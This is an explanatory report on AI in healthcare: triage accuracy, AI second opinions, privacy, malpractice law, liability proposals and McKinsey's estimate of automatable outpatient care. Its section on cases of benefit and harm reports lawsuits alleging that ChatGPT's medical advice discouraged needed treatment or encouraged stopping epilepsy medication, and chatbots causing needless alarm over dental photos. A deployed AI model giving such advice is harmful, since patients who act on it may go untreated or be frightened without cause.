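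Without AI, someone who has no doctor to call usually has to rely on their own judgment, which isn't very reliable. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviewed older studies in which LLMs chose the right level of care 58 to 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47 to 62 per cent for laypeople. Restricting the LLM to established rules might help. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 AMA flowcharts and took the correct path through them 99.1 per cent of the time, though only in simulated conversations.

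There is little evidence from real clinics. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies that met its criteria. All four tested programs that follow fixed rules, so none provides evidence about LLMs.

### Cases of benefit and harm

The best-known success involves a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT identified the cause.

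*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. In July 2026 a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, claimed that the advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. In October the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, sued, alleging that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and a court may disagree.

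We can't tell from cases like these whether chatbots help more people than they harm, but they do suggest that the risk depends on the kind of advice. The child's family had run out of explanations, and a wrong suggestion from ChatGPT would probably have led to another appointment. The two lawsuits concern people who allegedly went without treatment they needed, and a wrong answer in that situation can be fatal.

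Too much caution also causes problems. A dentist told Tanatarova that some patients arrive worried about extensive dental work because a chatbot commented on a photo of their teeth. Other AI products also perform poorly on photos. Researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten apps that analyse pictures for skin cancer, and none met the benchmarks for accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases and an AI in 85 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 per cent of cases. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both might be wrong in 10 per cent.

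| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 75 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 10 |
| Only the doctor right | 12 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| At least one right | 97 | 90 |

With independent errors, either the doctor or the AI, or both, are right in 97 cases, but this overstates the value of a second opinion because the patient doesn't know who is right when they disagree. If she always sides with the AI, she is right in 85 cases in either column, so the doctor's opinion adds nothing. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is right in 82.5 cases, which is worse than trusting the AI.

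She does better only if something can settle the disagreement, such as a blood test, a scan or a specialist. With a perfect test, she would get the right answer in 97 cases if the errors are independent and 90 if they overlap. An imperfect test can also help. With independent errors, the AI is right in 17 of the 29 cases where only the AI or the doctor is right, so the test must be right more than 59 per cent of the time to improve on siding with the AI. With overlapping errors, the threshold is 67 per cent.

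Most patients have no such test at home and will rely on their own judgment. Suppose a patient starts with the doctor's answer and responds to the AI as people in the Ada trial responded to the app. They switched to a correct answer 37 per cent of the time, and kept a correct answer 72 per cent of the time when the app's advice was wrong. The patient would be right in about 83 cases if the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, and 82 if they overlap. That is only slightly better than the doctor alone, even though the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

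Agreement between the doctor and the AI is also less reassuring when their errors overlap. If they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, their shared answer is right 96 per cent of the time in the first column and 88 per cent in the second. A patient who puts the doctor's diagnosis in the prompt makes her situation more like the second column, and she may end up more confident than she should be.

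### When it is worth asking

An AI second opinion is most useful when a diagnosis doesn't explain the symptoms or a treatment isn't working, and there is time to follow up. It is also sensible before a major decision that can wait a week, such as planned surgery. In both situations, a new suggestion can lead to a test or a referral, and a doctor can rule it out if it is wrong. It helps if the patient has the relevant records, since an AI that can search a long record may find something the doctor missed.

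The patient also has to take the AI's answer back to a doctor. Naheed Ali, a Florida physician, told Tanatarova that AI can help patients prepare for an appointment but should not be the final authority. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Benton (2026) interviews Jordan Dale, a hospital's chief medical information officer, who welcomes patients' use of the tool as long as they show him the chat. Reading the chat, rather than only hearing that ChatGPT disagrees, lets the doctor see what the patient left out. It may also improve the conversation. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes a study in which people thought a simulated doctor was lazier when an AI disagreed with it.

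A second opinion from AI is least useful in a possible emergency, when typing takes time and the patient should call for help. It is also a poor choice when the answer depends on a physical examination, or when the patient plans to stop a medicine because of it. A chatbot may be much better than nothing for a patient who can't afford a doctor, but she also has the least chance of getting a disagreement settled.

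### Privacy of uploaded records

The main US medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. Benton notes that it does not cover consumer AI tools. If a hospital provides a chatbot as part of its service, HIPAA generally applies. If a patient downloads her hospital record and uploads it to a chatbot she chose herself, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the chatbot company's.

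Her protection then comes mostly from the company's terms. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states have health data laws. But a promise can be narrow, and a company can change its terms. KFF notes that some AI companies have said they won't train their models on conversations with their health-specific products. That promise doesn't cover how long they keep a record or who else can obtain it. Kikuchi and colleagues report that some platforms have come under scrutiny for storing or selling people's health data.

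In KFF's poll, 41 per cent of people who had used AI for health, or 13 per cent of all adults, had given it personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had shared such information, 65 per cent were concerned about its privacy.

Kennedy plans for Americans to carry their full medical records on their phones and use AI to understand them, which would lead many more people to make this trade. A patient can limit the risk by removing her name and uploading only the pages that bear on her question. But she has to know which pages those are, and she might leave out one that matters, such as the old note about her reaction to ibuprofen.

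## Whether it is malpractice not to consult AI

Contrary to what two remarks at the MAHA summit implied, American law in 2026 has no general rule that a doctor who doesn't consult AI commits malpractice, which is negligence by a health professional that harms a patient. But courts have sometimes required a whole profession to adopt a precaution it had neglected, and they could one day do so with AI.

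### The two remarks

Littrell quotes Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, as telling the summit, "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today." Millon was speaking for himself. He didn't say who had this duty, but he presumably meant doctors, since patients can't commit malpractice.

Kennedy attributed the other remark to OpenAI's Sam Altman. In Littrell's account, Kennedy said Altman had told him that doctors who diagnose or prescribe "without at least checking AI" are now committing malpractice. In Defend Public Health's account, Altman said AI's advice had become so impressive that skipping it "should be" malpractice, which is an opinion about what the law ought to be rather than a claim about what it is. As far as is known, Altman has not confirmed or denied saying either.

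The remark fits Sam Altman's public views. In July 2025 he told a banking conference that ChatGPT could diagnose better than most doctors, according to Republic World's *ChatGPT Is Smarter Than Most Doctors, But I Still Want a Human* (2025). But he also said he did not want to trust his "medical fate" to ChatGPT "with no human doctor in the loop", as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman won't trust ChatGPT with his "medical fate"*. A doctor who consults AI and then decides would satisfy both views.

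OpenAI's policy document *Keeping Patients First* (2026), published in April, urges lawmakers to let licensed professionals use AI within their existing professional standards. It describes human practitioners as "ultimately responsible" for diagnosis and treatment, and it doesn't propose requiring anyone to use AI. The company would profit from such a requirement, since every doctor in the country would then need a product like the one it sells. OpenAI also helped sponsor the summit. Perrone reports that sponsors paid up to $300,000 and that many received speaking slots.

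### What a patient has to prove

Malpractice is mainly a matter of state law, but the outline is much the same everywhere. A patient who sues has to prove four things, each of them more likely than not:

- **Duty:** the doctor owed the patient care, which is rarely in dispute once the doctor has agreed to treat her.
- **Breach:** the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what the law expects of a reasonably competent physician in the same circumstances.
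- **Causation:** the breach led to the harm.
- **Damage:** the patient suffered a real injury.

The last requirement is enough to refute Millon's claim as he worded it. If a doctor never consults AI and her patient recovers, there is no damage and so no malpractice, whatever the standard of care is.

Breach is the element most in doubt. Jurors don't know how a competent cardiologist works, so courts rely on expert witnesses, usually doctors in the same field. They describe what their colleagues customarily do and support their testimony with clinical guidelines, textbooks and hospital policies. Courts usually treat a guideline as evidence of the standard of care, but not as conclusive.

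A patient who claimed that her doctor should have asked an AI would have trouble with all of this evidence. Most physicians now use AI at work, but that includes those who only have software draft their notes, so it doesn't establish a custom of checking diagnoses. No major guideline is known to tell doctors to consult an LLM before every diagnosis or prescription. The defence would easily find experts, since Defend Public Health cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70 per cent of doctors called the accuracy and reliability of AI output a hurdle to clinical use. It could also cite the joint statement, in which six national organisations object to the idea that doctors need to consult AI first.

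Causation would also be difficult to prove. The patient has to show that AI would probably have given the right answer, that her doctor would have acted on it, and that she would then have avoided the harm. Everett's trial, in which AI raised clinicians' scores from 75 per cent to between 82 and 85, gives a rough idea of the odds. If those scores are treated as shares of cases, AI prevented between 28 and 40 per cent of the errors. That is less than half, so the average error doesn't meet the usual test. An individual patient could still win if her case was one that almost any LLM would have solved, and some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery even when the chance was below half.

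Many patients with a good claim would not need to mention AI. Suppose the woman with the painful knee gets naproxen from a doctor who never asked whether she had reacted badly to similar drugs. Competent doctors already ask this, so he is negligent under the ordinary standard. A duty to consult AI would matter only if the doctor did everything a competent colleague without AI would do. For example, he might ask about past reactions, be told there were none because she has forgotten hers, and miss the note on page 700.

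### Tugboats and eye tests

Following custom doesn't always protect a defendant. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the forecasts that other tugs heeded by taking shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner liable even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide in the end what precautions the law requires. He noted that an adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable.

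The Washington Supreme Court applied the same idea to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists for about nine years before they measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. By then she was 32 and had permanently lost much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still held the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight.

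These two cases are the best legal support for Altman's reported view. Asking an LLM is also cheap and quick, and it would occasionally catch something terrible. A court that followed *Helling* might not excuse a doctor for failing to ask just because most doctors don't.

The comparison is weaker on harm. An eye pressure test takes a moment, but if it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy young people, it would raise 1,250 false alarms for every true case of glaucoma. The *Helling* court paid little attention to these false alarms. Consulting an LLM about every patient would also raise false alarms, some of which would lead to scans and biopsies. An LLM can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, whereas the radio would have given the tugs' captains a forecast they otherwise lacked.

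Outside medicine, courts have widely followed *The T.J. Hooper* in treating custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In medicine, most states long let the profession's own custom define the standard of care. Few courts followed *Helling*. Washington's legislature tried to undo the decision in 1975, but the state's supreme court held in 1979 that the rule had survived.

The profession's special treatment has since weakened. In 2000 the law professor Philip Peters counted a dozen states whose courts had expressly refused to be bound by medical custom, and nine more whose courts described the doctor's duty in terms of what is reasonable. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a restatement of malpractice law that also relies less on custom. Courts would therefore be more open now than in 1974 to a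 claim that all doctors were wrong not to check with AI, but the patient would still need convincing evidence that checking improves care.

### The risk of following unusual advice

Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, thinks the law discourages doctors from acting on AI's advice when it matters most. On a February podcast that Littrell quotes, he said that if a doctor follows an AI recommendation that differs from the standard of care and the patient does badly, the doctor has "by definition" violated the standard. If the patient does well, there is no damage and no lawsuit. The table extends his reasoning to the other combinations.

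| AI's advice | What the doctor does | Patient does well | Patient does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | No claim | Probably not liable |
| Standard care | Ignores it and gives unusual care | No claim | Probably liable, with the AI's advice as evidence |
| Unusual care | Follows it | No claim | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Ignores it and gives standard care | No claim | Probably not liable, though jurors may hold the ignored advice against the doctor |

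Suppose the standard treatment helps 80 patients in 100 and an unusual one recommended by AI helps 90. If a doctor follows the AI with 100 patients, ten are not helped, and all ten can argue that she departed from the standard. With the standard treatment she would have had twenty failures, but a good defence in every one. Following the AI is better for her patients but puts her at greater legal risk, because her successes don't help her in court.

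"By definition" goes too far. A doctor can call experts to defend an unusual treatment, many states accept an approach that a respectable minority of physicians use, and the patient has to prove that the treatment caused the harm. But the general point is sound. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen made it in *JAMA* in 2019, concluding that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm a decision the doctor would have made anyway. Using AI only this way gives up most of the benefit of an AI that is better than the doctor.

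It also limits what a duty to consult AI could achieve. If doctors must consult it but take a risk whenever they act on an unusual answer, the duty will mostly help patients whose doctor has overlooked a standard step and gets a reminder. That would still be worth having, because doctors often overlook standard steps.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Mock jurors seem harder on doctors who overrule AI than Anderson's argument suggests. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. When told that AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung cancer case. Participants were less likely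 to side with the patient when AI had also missed the abnormality.

Some of Bernstein's participants read a version in which nobody used AI, and they also judged the radiologist less harshly than those who knew he had overruled a correct AI warning. This is a problem for Millon's position. If real jurors think the same way, a doctor who never consults AI is safer in court than one who consults it, disagrees and turns out to be wrong.

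Jurors in this study also knew that the AI had been right. In practice, a radiologist who dismisses a warning usually can't be sure it is wrong, and may have dismissed dozens of false ones that week. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them how often the AI made mistakes. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein's group has also found that double-checking AI's results may reduce a doctor's risk. Bernstein worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering follow-up scans that patients don't need.

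An earlier experiment tested Anderson's argument more directly. In 2021 the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI's advice and whose patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to provide standard care, but rejecting advice to provide unusual care did not help the doctor in the same way. Ordinary people apparently regard both custom and AI's advice as signs of reasonable care, so providing unusual treatment on AI's advice may be less legally risky than Anderson thinks.

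Participants in experiments like these read short summaries, while a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates. A judge can also dismiss a case before it reaches a jury, and most malpractice claims end without a trial. But lawyers settle claims partly based on what they think jurors would do, so jurors' attitudes can affect doctors who never go to court.

### The AMA's framework and its critics' likely objections

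Physicians in the AMA's survey named clear liability rules as one of their top priorities for regulating AI, Littrell reports. The association published a liability proposal on 29 October 2026, a month after the summit. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, explains that it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and holds each accountable for its own part. The proposal also targets indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These contract terms make one party cover another's legal costs, and an AI company can use them to make its customers pay for its product's mistakes.

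*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA also called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product to be held responsible for the errors this causes.

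The AMA's best argument concerns errors that a doctor can't detect. An AI might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information it used. Liability for such an error wouldn't make the physician more careful, but it might lead the developer to fix the product. People also consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins University researchers cited by Bettelheim.

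The proposal is in tension with the joint statement's emphasis on physicians' responsibility. The two are compatible in principle, because a doctor can accept responsibility for her own judgment without accepting it for a hidden software fault. They are harder to reconcile in an ordinary case, such as when an AI recommends the wrong drug and a busy doctor approves it. She used the product as intended, but she was there to catch that mistake. A broad legal shield would give her less reason to look carefully, and doctors already tend to accept a machine's wrong advice.

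Developers say the doctor is responsible. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If courts accept terms like these and legislatures also protect doctors, an injured patient may have nobody left to sue. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do. That would help injured patients, but they would still have to prove a fault in a model that outsiders can't easily examine.

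The shield could also make doctors who don't consult AI more vulnerable to malpractice claims, which the AMA presumably doesn't intend. Protected doctors would have less to fear from following AI, so more of them would consult it. Once most doctors in a specialty did, an expert could truthfully testify that consulting AI was customary, which would weaken the defense of a doctor who hadn't.

### Cases and statutes since 2025

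As far as is known, no American court has found a doctor negligent for failing to consult an LLM, and no state or federal statute requires doctors to consult one. Lawmakers have concentrated on doctors who use AI. A Texas law in force since September 2025, for example, doesn't require practitioners to use AI in diagnosis but lets them do so if they review the records it creates and tell the patient.

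The lawsuits so far are over bad advice from AI, not over doctors failing to consult it. Scott Winters, the Florida man with blood clots in his lungs, accuses OpenAI in his suit of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard users who ask about their health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion isn't using it as a substitute for care, so Pusateri didn't contradict Millon outright. But a lawyer defending a doctor accused of not consulting ChatGPT could ask the jury why a doctor must consult a product whose maker describes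 it this way.

### How it could become malpractice

Despite his warning, Anderson expects that "eventually, AI will become the standard of care". He thinks the change will be "piecemeal", at different times in different places. This seems more likely than a sudden general duty to consult AI, because the evidence for AI varies widely from one task to another.

An older case shows that the law can require a new device before every hospital has it. In 1987 a young woman suffered brain damage under anaesthesia at the Washington Hospital Center, which had not supplied a carbon dioxide monitor that could have revealed the problem in time. An appeals court in the District of Columbia ruled in 1990 that a jury could find the hospital negligent. Several other teaching hospitals already used the monitors, medical publications had recommended them, and the hospital's head of anaesthesia had asked for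 them.

The law could come to expect doctors to use a search tool inside a hospital's record system in the same way. Suppose a hospital has a tool that reliably finds old drug reactions, and its policy tells doctors to run it before prescribing. A doctor who skips it and prescribes naproxen to the woman with the forgotten reaction would have a hard time defending himself today, because he ignored both his hospital's policy and an easy precaution. Doctors at a hospital without such a tool probably aren't negligent for prescribing without it. The hospital might be, if enough others have bought one, just as the owner of the tugs was liable for sending them out without radios.

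For diagnosis in general, there is no proof yet that patients do better when their doctors check with AI. The Kenyan trial that Ranji described didn't provide it. A few large trials with better results would give guideline writers a reason to recommend checking and a patient's expert witness evidence to cite. A legislature could also require doctors to check.

*When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 paper by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, warned that a legal duty to use AI could backfire. It argued that once AI diagnoses are demonstrably better than doctors', existing malpractice law will require doctors to use them. Doctors would then have little legal reason to disagree with the AI, and hospitals would have little financial reason to keep paying for doctors' judgment. Over time, fewer people would be able to notice when the AI was wrong. The paper proposed changing the law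 to keep doctors meaningfully involved. The six physician groups want something similar, but Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau proposed it because they expected AI to be better than doctors.

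## McKinsey's estimate that AI can perform 16 to 22 percent of care

In the week of the MAHA summit, the consulting firm McKinsey published an estimate that AI "already can perform 16% to 22% of U.S. outpatient care", according to Landi's one-sentence summary. Americans make about a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so if the estimate refers to visits, it covers 160 to 220 million of them. The visits AI could most easily take over are the short ones, and many patients who need a doctor's time aren't getting it now, so the estimate doesn't imply that about a fifth of doctors are no longer needed.

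The estimate probably comes from *The AI-powered future of care*, an article listed on McKinsey's *Insights on Healthcare* web page. According to the summary there, AI "won't replace clinicians", can improve quality and access, and will change the workforce, payments and the number of patients.

### What the percentage counts

It is unclear from Landi's sentence whether the share of outpatient care is a share of visits, of the tasks within them, of clinicians' hours or of spending, and the same AI would get a different percentage on each. When a patient has a sore throat, for example, an AI can ask about the symptoms, decide whether a test is needed, explain the result and write the note, but somebody has to swab the throat. AI can therefore do most of the tasks in this visit, but the visit wouldn't be included in a count of those AI can handle from start to finish.

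Visits are a natural unit for outpatient care, and the McKinsey Health Institute, another part of the firm, uses them in a separate model of American primary care. Other McKinsey estimates use working hours or dollars. The McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's economic research arm, concluded that AI and robots could already perform 57 per cent of the hours Americans work in all occupations, according to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (2025). In 2023 Sahni, a McKinsey consultant, and his co-authors, including the Harvard economist David Cutler, estimated that wider use of AI could save 5 to 10 per cent of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year.

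These numbers are consistent. An AI might handle a fifth of visits and save very little money, because routine office visits are cheap compared with operations and hospital stays. Sahni's estimate also covers paperwork and other work outside the consulting room.

### How such an estimate is made

Landi's summary doesn't describe McKinsey's method, but any estimate of this kind depends on how the estimators divide care into parts, which parts they judge AI can do, and how they add those parts up.

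One of the few independent estimates with a published method comes from Collab365 (2026), a small technology site with no special authority on medicine. It covers "physicians, all other", a US government category for doctors whose specialty has no category of its own, and divides their work into 101 tasks. It rates each task on five points:

- whether a model can produce the output
- whether the work needs a body in the room
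- whether it needs a legally accountable person
- whether it depends on a person being trusted in the moment
- how much data exists

A formula then combines the ratings, giving more weight to more important tasks. The result is 29 out of 100, which the site calls low exposure, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 35.

The score of 29 looks a little higher than McKinsey's range, but the two are hard to compare. The score isn't the percentage of the work that AI can do. It combines AI's ability with law and trust, so a task that AI does perfectly still scores lower if the law requires a person to be responsible for it. The category also leaves out family doctors, general internists and paediatricians, who provide much of the outpatient care in question.

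The standard for "can perform" matters at least as much as how the work is divided. A widely cited 2023 paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania counted a task as exposed to LLMs if they could halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. That is a fairly low standard, since a person still does the task. Sahni's team used a stricter one, counting specific uses of existing technology that organisations could put in place within five years without harming quality or access. An even stricter estimate for medicine could count only visits where patients do at least as well with AI alone. Very few trials have tested that, so such an estimate would have to rely largely on expert judgment.

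The percentage also depends on how analysts count work that a physician signs off on. If AI questions the patient and drafts a plan that a doctor approves, one analyst could credit the visit to AI and another to the doctor. The first would report a much higher percentage, even if they agreed on what AI can do.

A range such as 16 to 22 percent could come from a single judgment of this kind. Suppose that 16 of every 100 outpatient visits need only a conversation and a prescription, and that another six also need a routine blood test. AI can perform 22 of those visits if it can order the test and act on the result, but only 16 if a clinician has to do that. These numbers are invented, but a modest disagreement like this about what AI may do can move the estimate by 60 million visits a year.

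### Can, may, does and will

Landi's wording, "already can perform", describes what AI can do now. The studies comparing AI with doctors make such a claim plausible for conversation, diagnosis and choosing routine treatment, although most of them used written or simulated cases. They don't show what share of visits consists only of those tasks.

The law allows AI to do much less than McKinsey estimates it can. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. States have since expanded a few narrow experiments, but these cover far less than a fifth of outpatient care.

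AI's current contribution to care is harder to measure, because it mostly supplements doctors' work. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which many physicians used AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions. A doctor who looks up a drug interaction with AI has still seen the patient herself. Many patients also ask a chatbot about a symptom and never book an appointment, and official counts of outpatient care don't include those conversations.

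McKinsey's own summary rejects the claim that AI will remove a fifth of doctors' jobs. Its financial forecasts don't suggest a collapse either. In *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, Patel and Singhal (2026) expect the earnings of office-based physicians' practices to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030, faster than those of most other providers. This is limited evidence about jobs, since a practice could earn more by employing fewer doctors. But McKinsey evidently doesn't expect patients to abandon doctors' offices for chatbots by 2030.

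McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. A large estimate gives hospital executives a reason to hire consultants, and a promise that clinicians will keep their jobs makes the advice easier for a hospital to accept. McKinsey's *The real future of work in healthcare* cites the firm's own experience of productivity gains of up to 40 per cent from using AI in billing. This doesn't make the 16 to 22 per cent estimate wrong, but it is a good reason to want the method checked by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

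Even if AI can do a task, it also has to be worth paying for. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that about 20 per cent of work across the whole economy, weighted by its economic value, was exposed to AI, but that firms would find only about 23 per cent of that profitable to automate within ten years, or less than 5 per cent of all work. His 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, and AI has become much cheaper and more capable since, so it would be a mistake to apply it to McKinsey's figure. But a clinic would still have to connect the AI to its records, insure against its errors and persuade patients to use it. Persuading patients may be difficult, since Bain's *AI Is Still Far from Becoming the Doctor Patients Prefer* finds that they want to see their physician in person even for minor illnesses.

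### Why a fifth of visits is less than a fifth of the work

Suppose a group of doctors handles 1,000 visits, and AI takes over the 200 simplest. Each of those would take a doctor 10 minutes, while the other 800 average 22.5 minutes. The average across all 1,000 is 20 minutes, close to the real figure for primary care. Suppose also that insurers pay $100 for a simple visit and $150 for any other.

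| | Simple visits | Other visits | Share taken by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of visits | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Physicians' time | 2,000 minutes | 18,000 minutes | 10% |
| Payments | $20,000 | $120,000 | 14% |

The same change is 20, 10 or 14 per cent of care, depending on the unit of measurement. The 10 per cent figure is the relevant one for doctors' workload. If the practice loses the payments for those visits, its income falls by 14 per cent but its work falls by only 10 per cent, which gives doctors a reason to resist the change even if they find simple visits dull.

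The saving shrinks if a doctor has to check what AI does. *The next medical provider*, a sketch by the venture capital firm Primary, describes a hypothetical primary care doctor who signs off 200 AI-drafted visits a day and remains accountable for them. Today a doctor handles about 20 fifteen-minute visits. In an eight-hour day, 200 visits would leave 2.4 minutes for each. At that speed, checking the 200 simple visits would take 480 minutes and reduce the saving from 10 per cent of the doctors' time to 7.6 per cent. But the experiments on hybrid care give little reason to think that a doctor approving 200 plans a day would catch many mistakes.

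The example also assumes that somebody can pick out the 200 simplest visits in advance. The woman with the painful knee wants a stronger painkiller, which sounds simple until someone finds her old reaction to ibuprofen or hears about her black stools. If AI takes visits based on what patients say they want, some of its 200 will be more serious than they looked. It will have to recognise those and pass them to a doctor, who may need more than 10 minutes for each.

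The remaining work is also harder for doctors. A doctor who used to see 20 patients in 400 minutes would now see about 18, none of them simple. Some doctors would welcome this as the work they trained for. Others may miss the easy visits, which give them a rest and a chance to get to know a patient before she is seriously ill.

### Whether doctors would have less to do

Those who want AI to take over routine care argue that there aren't enough doctors. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects that the country will be short of between 13,500 and 86,000 physicians by 2036. The founders of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, answered their critics by writing that the greatest risk is to keep relying on "a system that cannot meet current or future demand", Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports. They want AI to manage routine tasks while physicians concentrate on complex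 decisions. They profit if AI does so, but the shortage they describe is real.

The best evidence for it may be a calculation by Justin Porter and colleagues (2022) that one American primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give 2,500 adults all the care that guidelines recommend. Preventive care would take 14.1 hours, long-term conditions 7.2, and new illnesses, including most sore throats and rashes, 2.2. So even if AI took over every new illness, it would remove only about 8 per cent of the recommended work, leaving the doctor with more than 24 hours of work a day. If it could also handle much of the screening, advice and follow-up, it would help far more, mostly by providing care that patients don't get now.

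Some people expect a much bigger change. According to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, Eric Larsen, a former health executive who now works in investment, argues that health care is more exposed to disruption by generative AI than any other industry. In Pifer Parduhn (2026), *AI is coming for primary care*, an executive at a wearable device company talks of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". Pifer Parduhn reports that experts are divided over whether AI will let primary care doctors manage more patients or replace them. Investors are taking the idea seriously. In November, Oura, which makes rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company.

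Wachter, the physician who compared doctors with hotel doormen, is somewhere in between. He is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine, but the interview in which he says so is titled *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026). If cost is the problem, employers may use AI to reduce the number of clinicians even where patients would benefit from more.

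Radiology gives reason to be cautious about confident forecasts. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became useful for reading scans, but doctors kept ordering more scans, and nearly a decade later American hospitals were struggling to hire enough radiologists. Primary care may turn out differently because chatbots deal directly with patients, unlike AI that reads scans. But in both fields, making a service cheaper and faster can lead people to use more of it.

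Online doctors' visits have already had this effect. In 2017 Scott Ashwood, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues studied insured patients who used a telehealth service for coughs, colds and similar infections. Only 12 per cent of the online visits replaced a visit to another provider. The rest were new, and spending on these illnesses went up.

If AI followed the same pattern, the 200 visits it took from doctors in the example would be 12 per cent of its total. It would handle about 1,670 visits, of which about 1,470 would be new. Suppose AI refers some of those new patients to a doctor, who spends 22.5 minutes with each. The 2,000 minutes the doctors saved would cover 89 such visits, so if AI referred just 6 per cent of its new patients, the doctors would be as busy as before. Many of the new patients might be better off for having asked, but a count of doctors' hours leaves out that benefit.

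In *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions and Break the System*, a report for investors, Riccio and George (2026) expect something similar on a national scale. They think AI will increase the use and cost of care for five to seven years before it lowers them.

AI can also lengthen the visits doctors still handle. George Smith, a physician at a primary care clinic in Silicon Valley, writes in *Artificial intelligence disrupts health care delivery* (Smith, 2026) that about half of his visits are now with patients who have consulted ChatGPT and arrive with "an answer" that he has to debate. His patients are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. But if these debates added three minutes each to half of the 800 remaining visits in the example, they would take up 1,200 of the 2,000 minutes AI had saved.

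How practices are paid largely determines who gets any time left over. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026) describes a discussion at a November health technology conference that turned into a debate about payment incentives. A practice that earns a fee for each visit has a reason to fill the 2,000 minutes with 89 more patients. One that receives a fixed sum per patient can spend the time on its existing patients, though it could also enrol more or employ fewer doctors. Dividing the 2,000 minutes among the 800 remaining visits would give each patient another two and a half minutes, enough to nearly double the time that clinicians in the veterans' health system spent reviewing the chart during a visit.

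## Expertise, trust and responsibility

Diagnostic scores and estimates of how much care AI can perform leave out what the six physician groups value most in a doctor. Their joint statement contains an argument about it, although they never set it out step by step. It runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors judge each patient in context.
2. Doctors take responsibility for the care they provide.
3. Good care depends on patients' trust in their doctors.
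4. Calling AI better informed than doctors weakens that trust.
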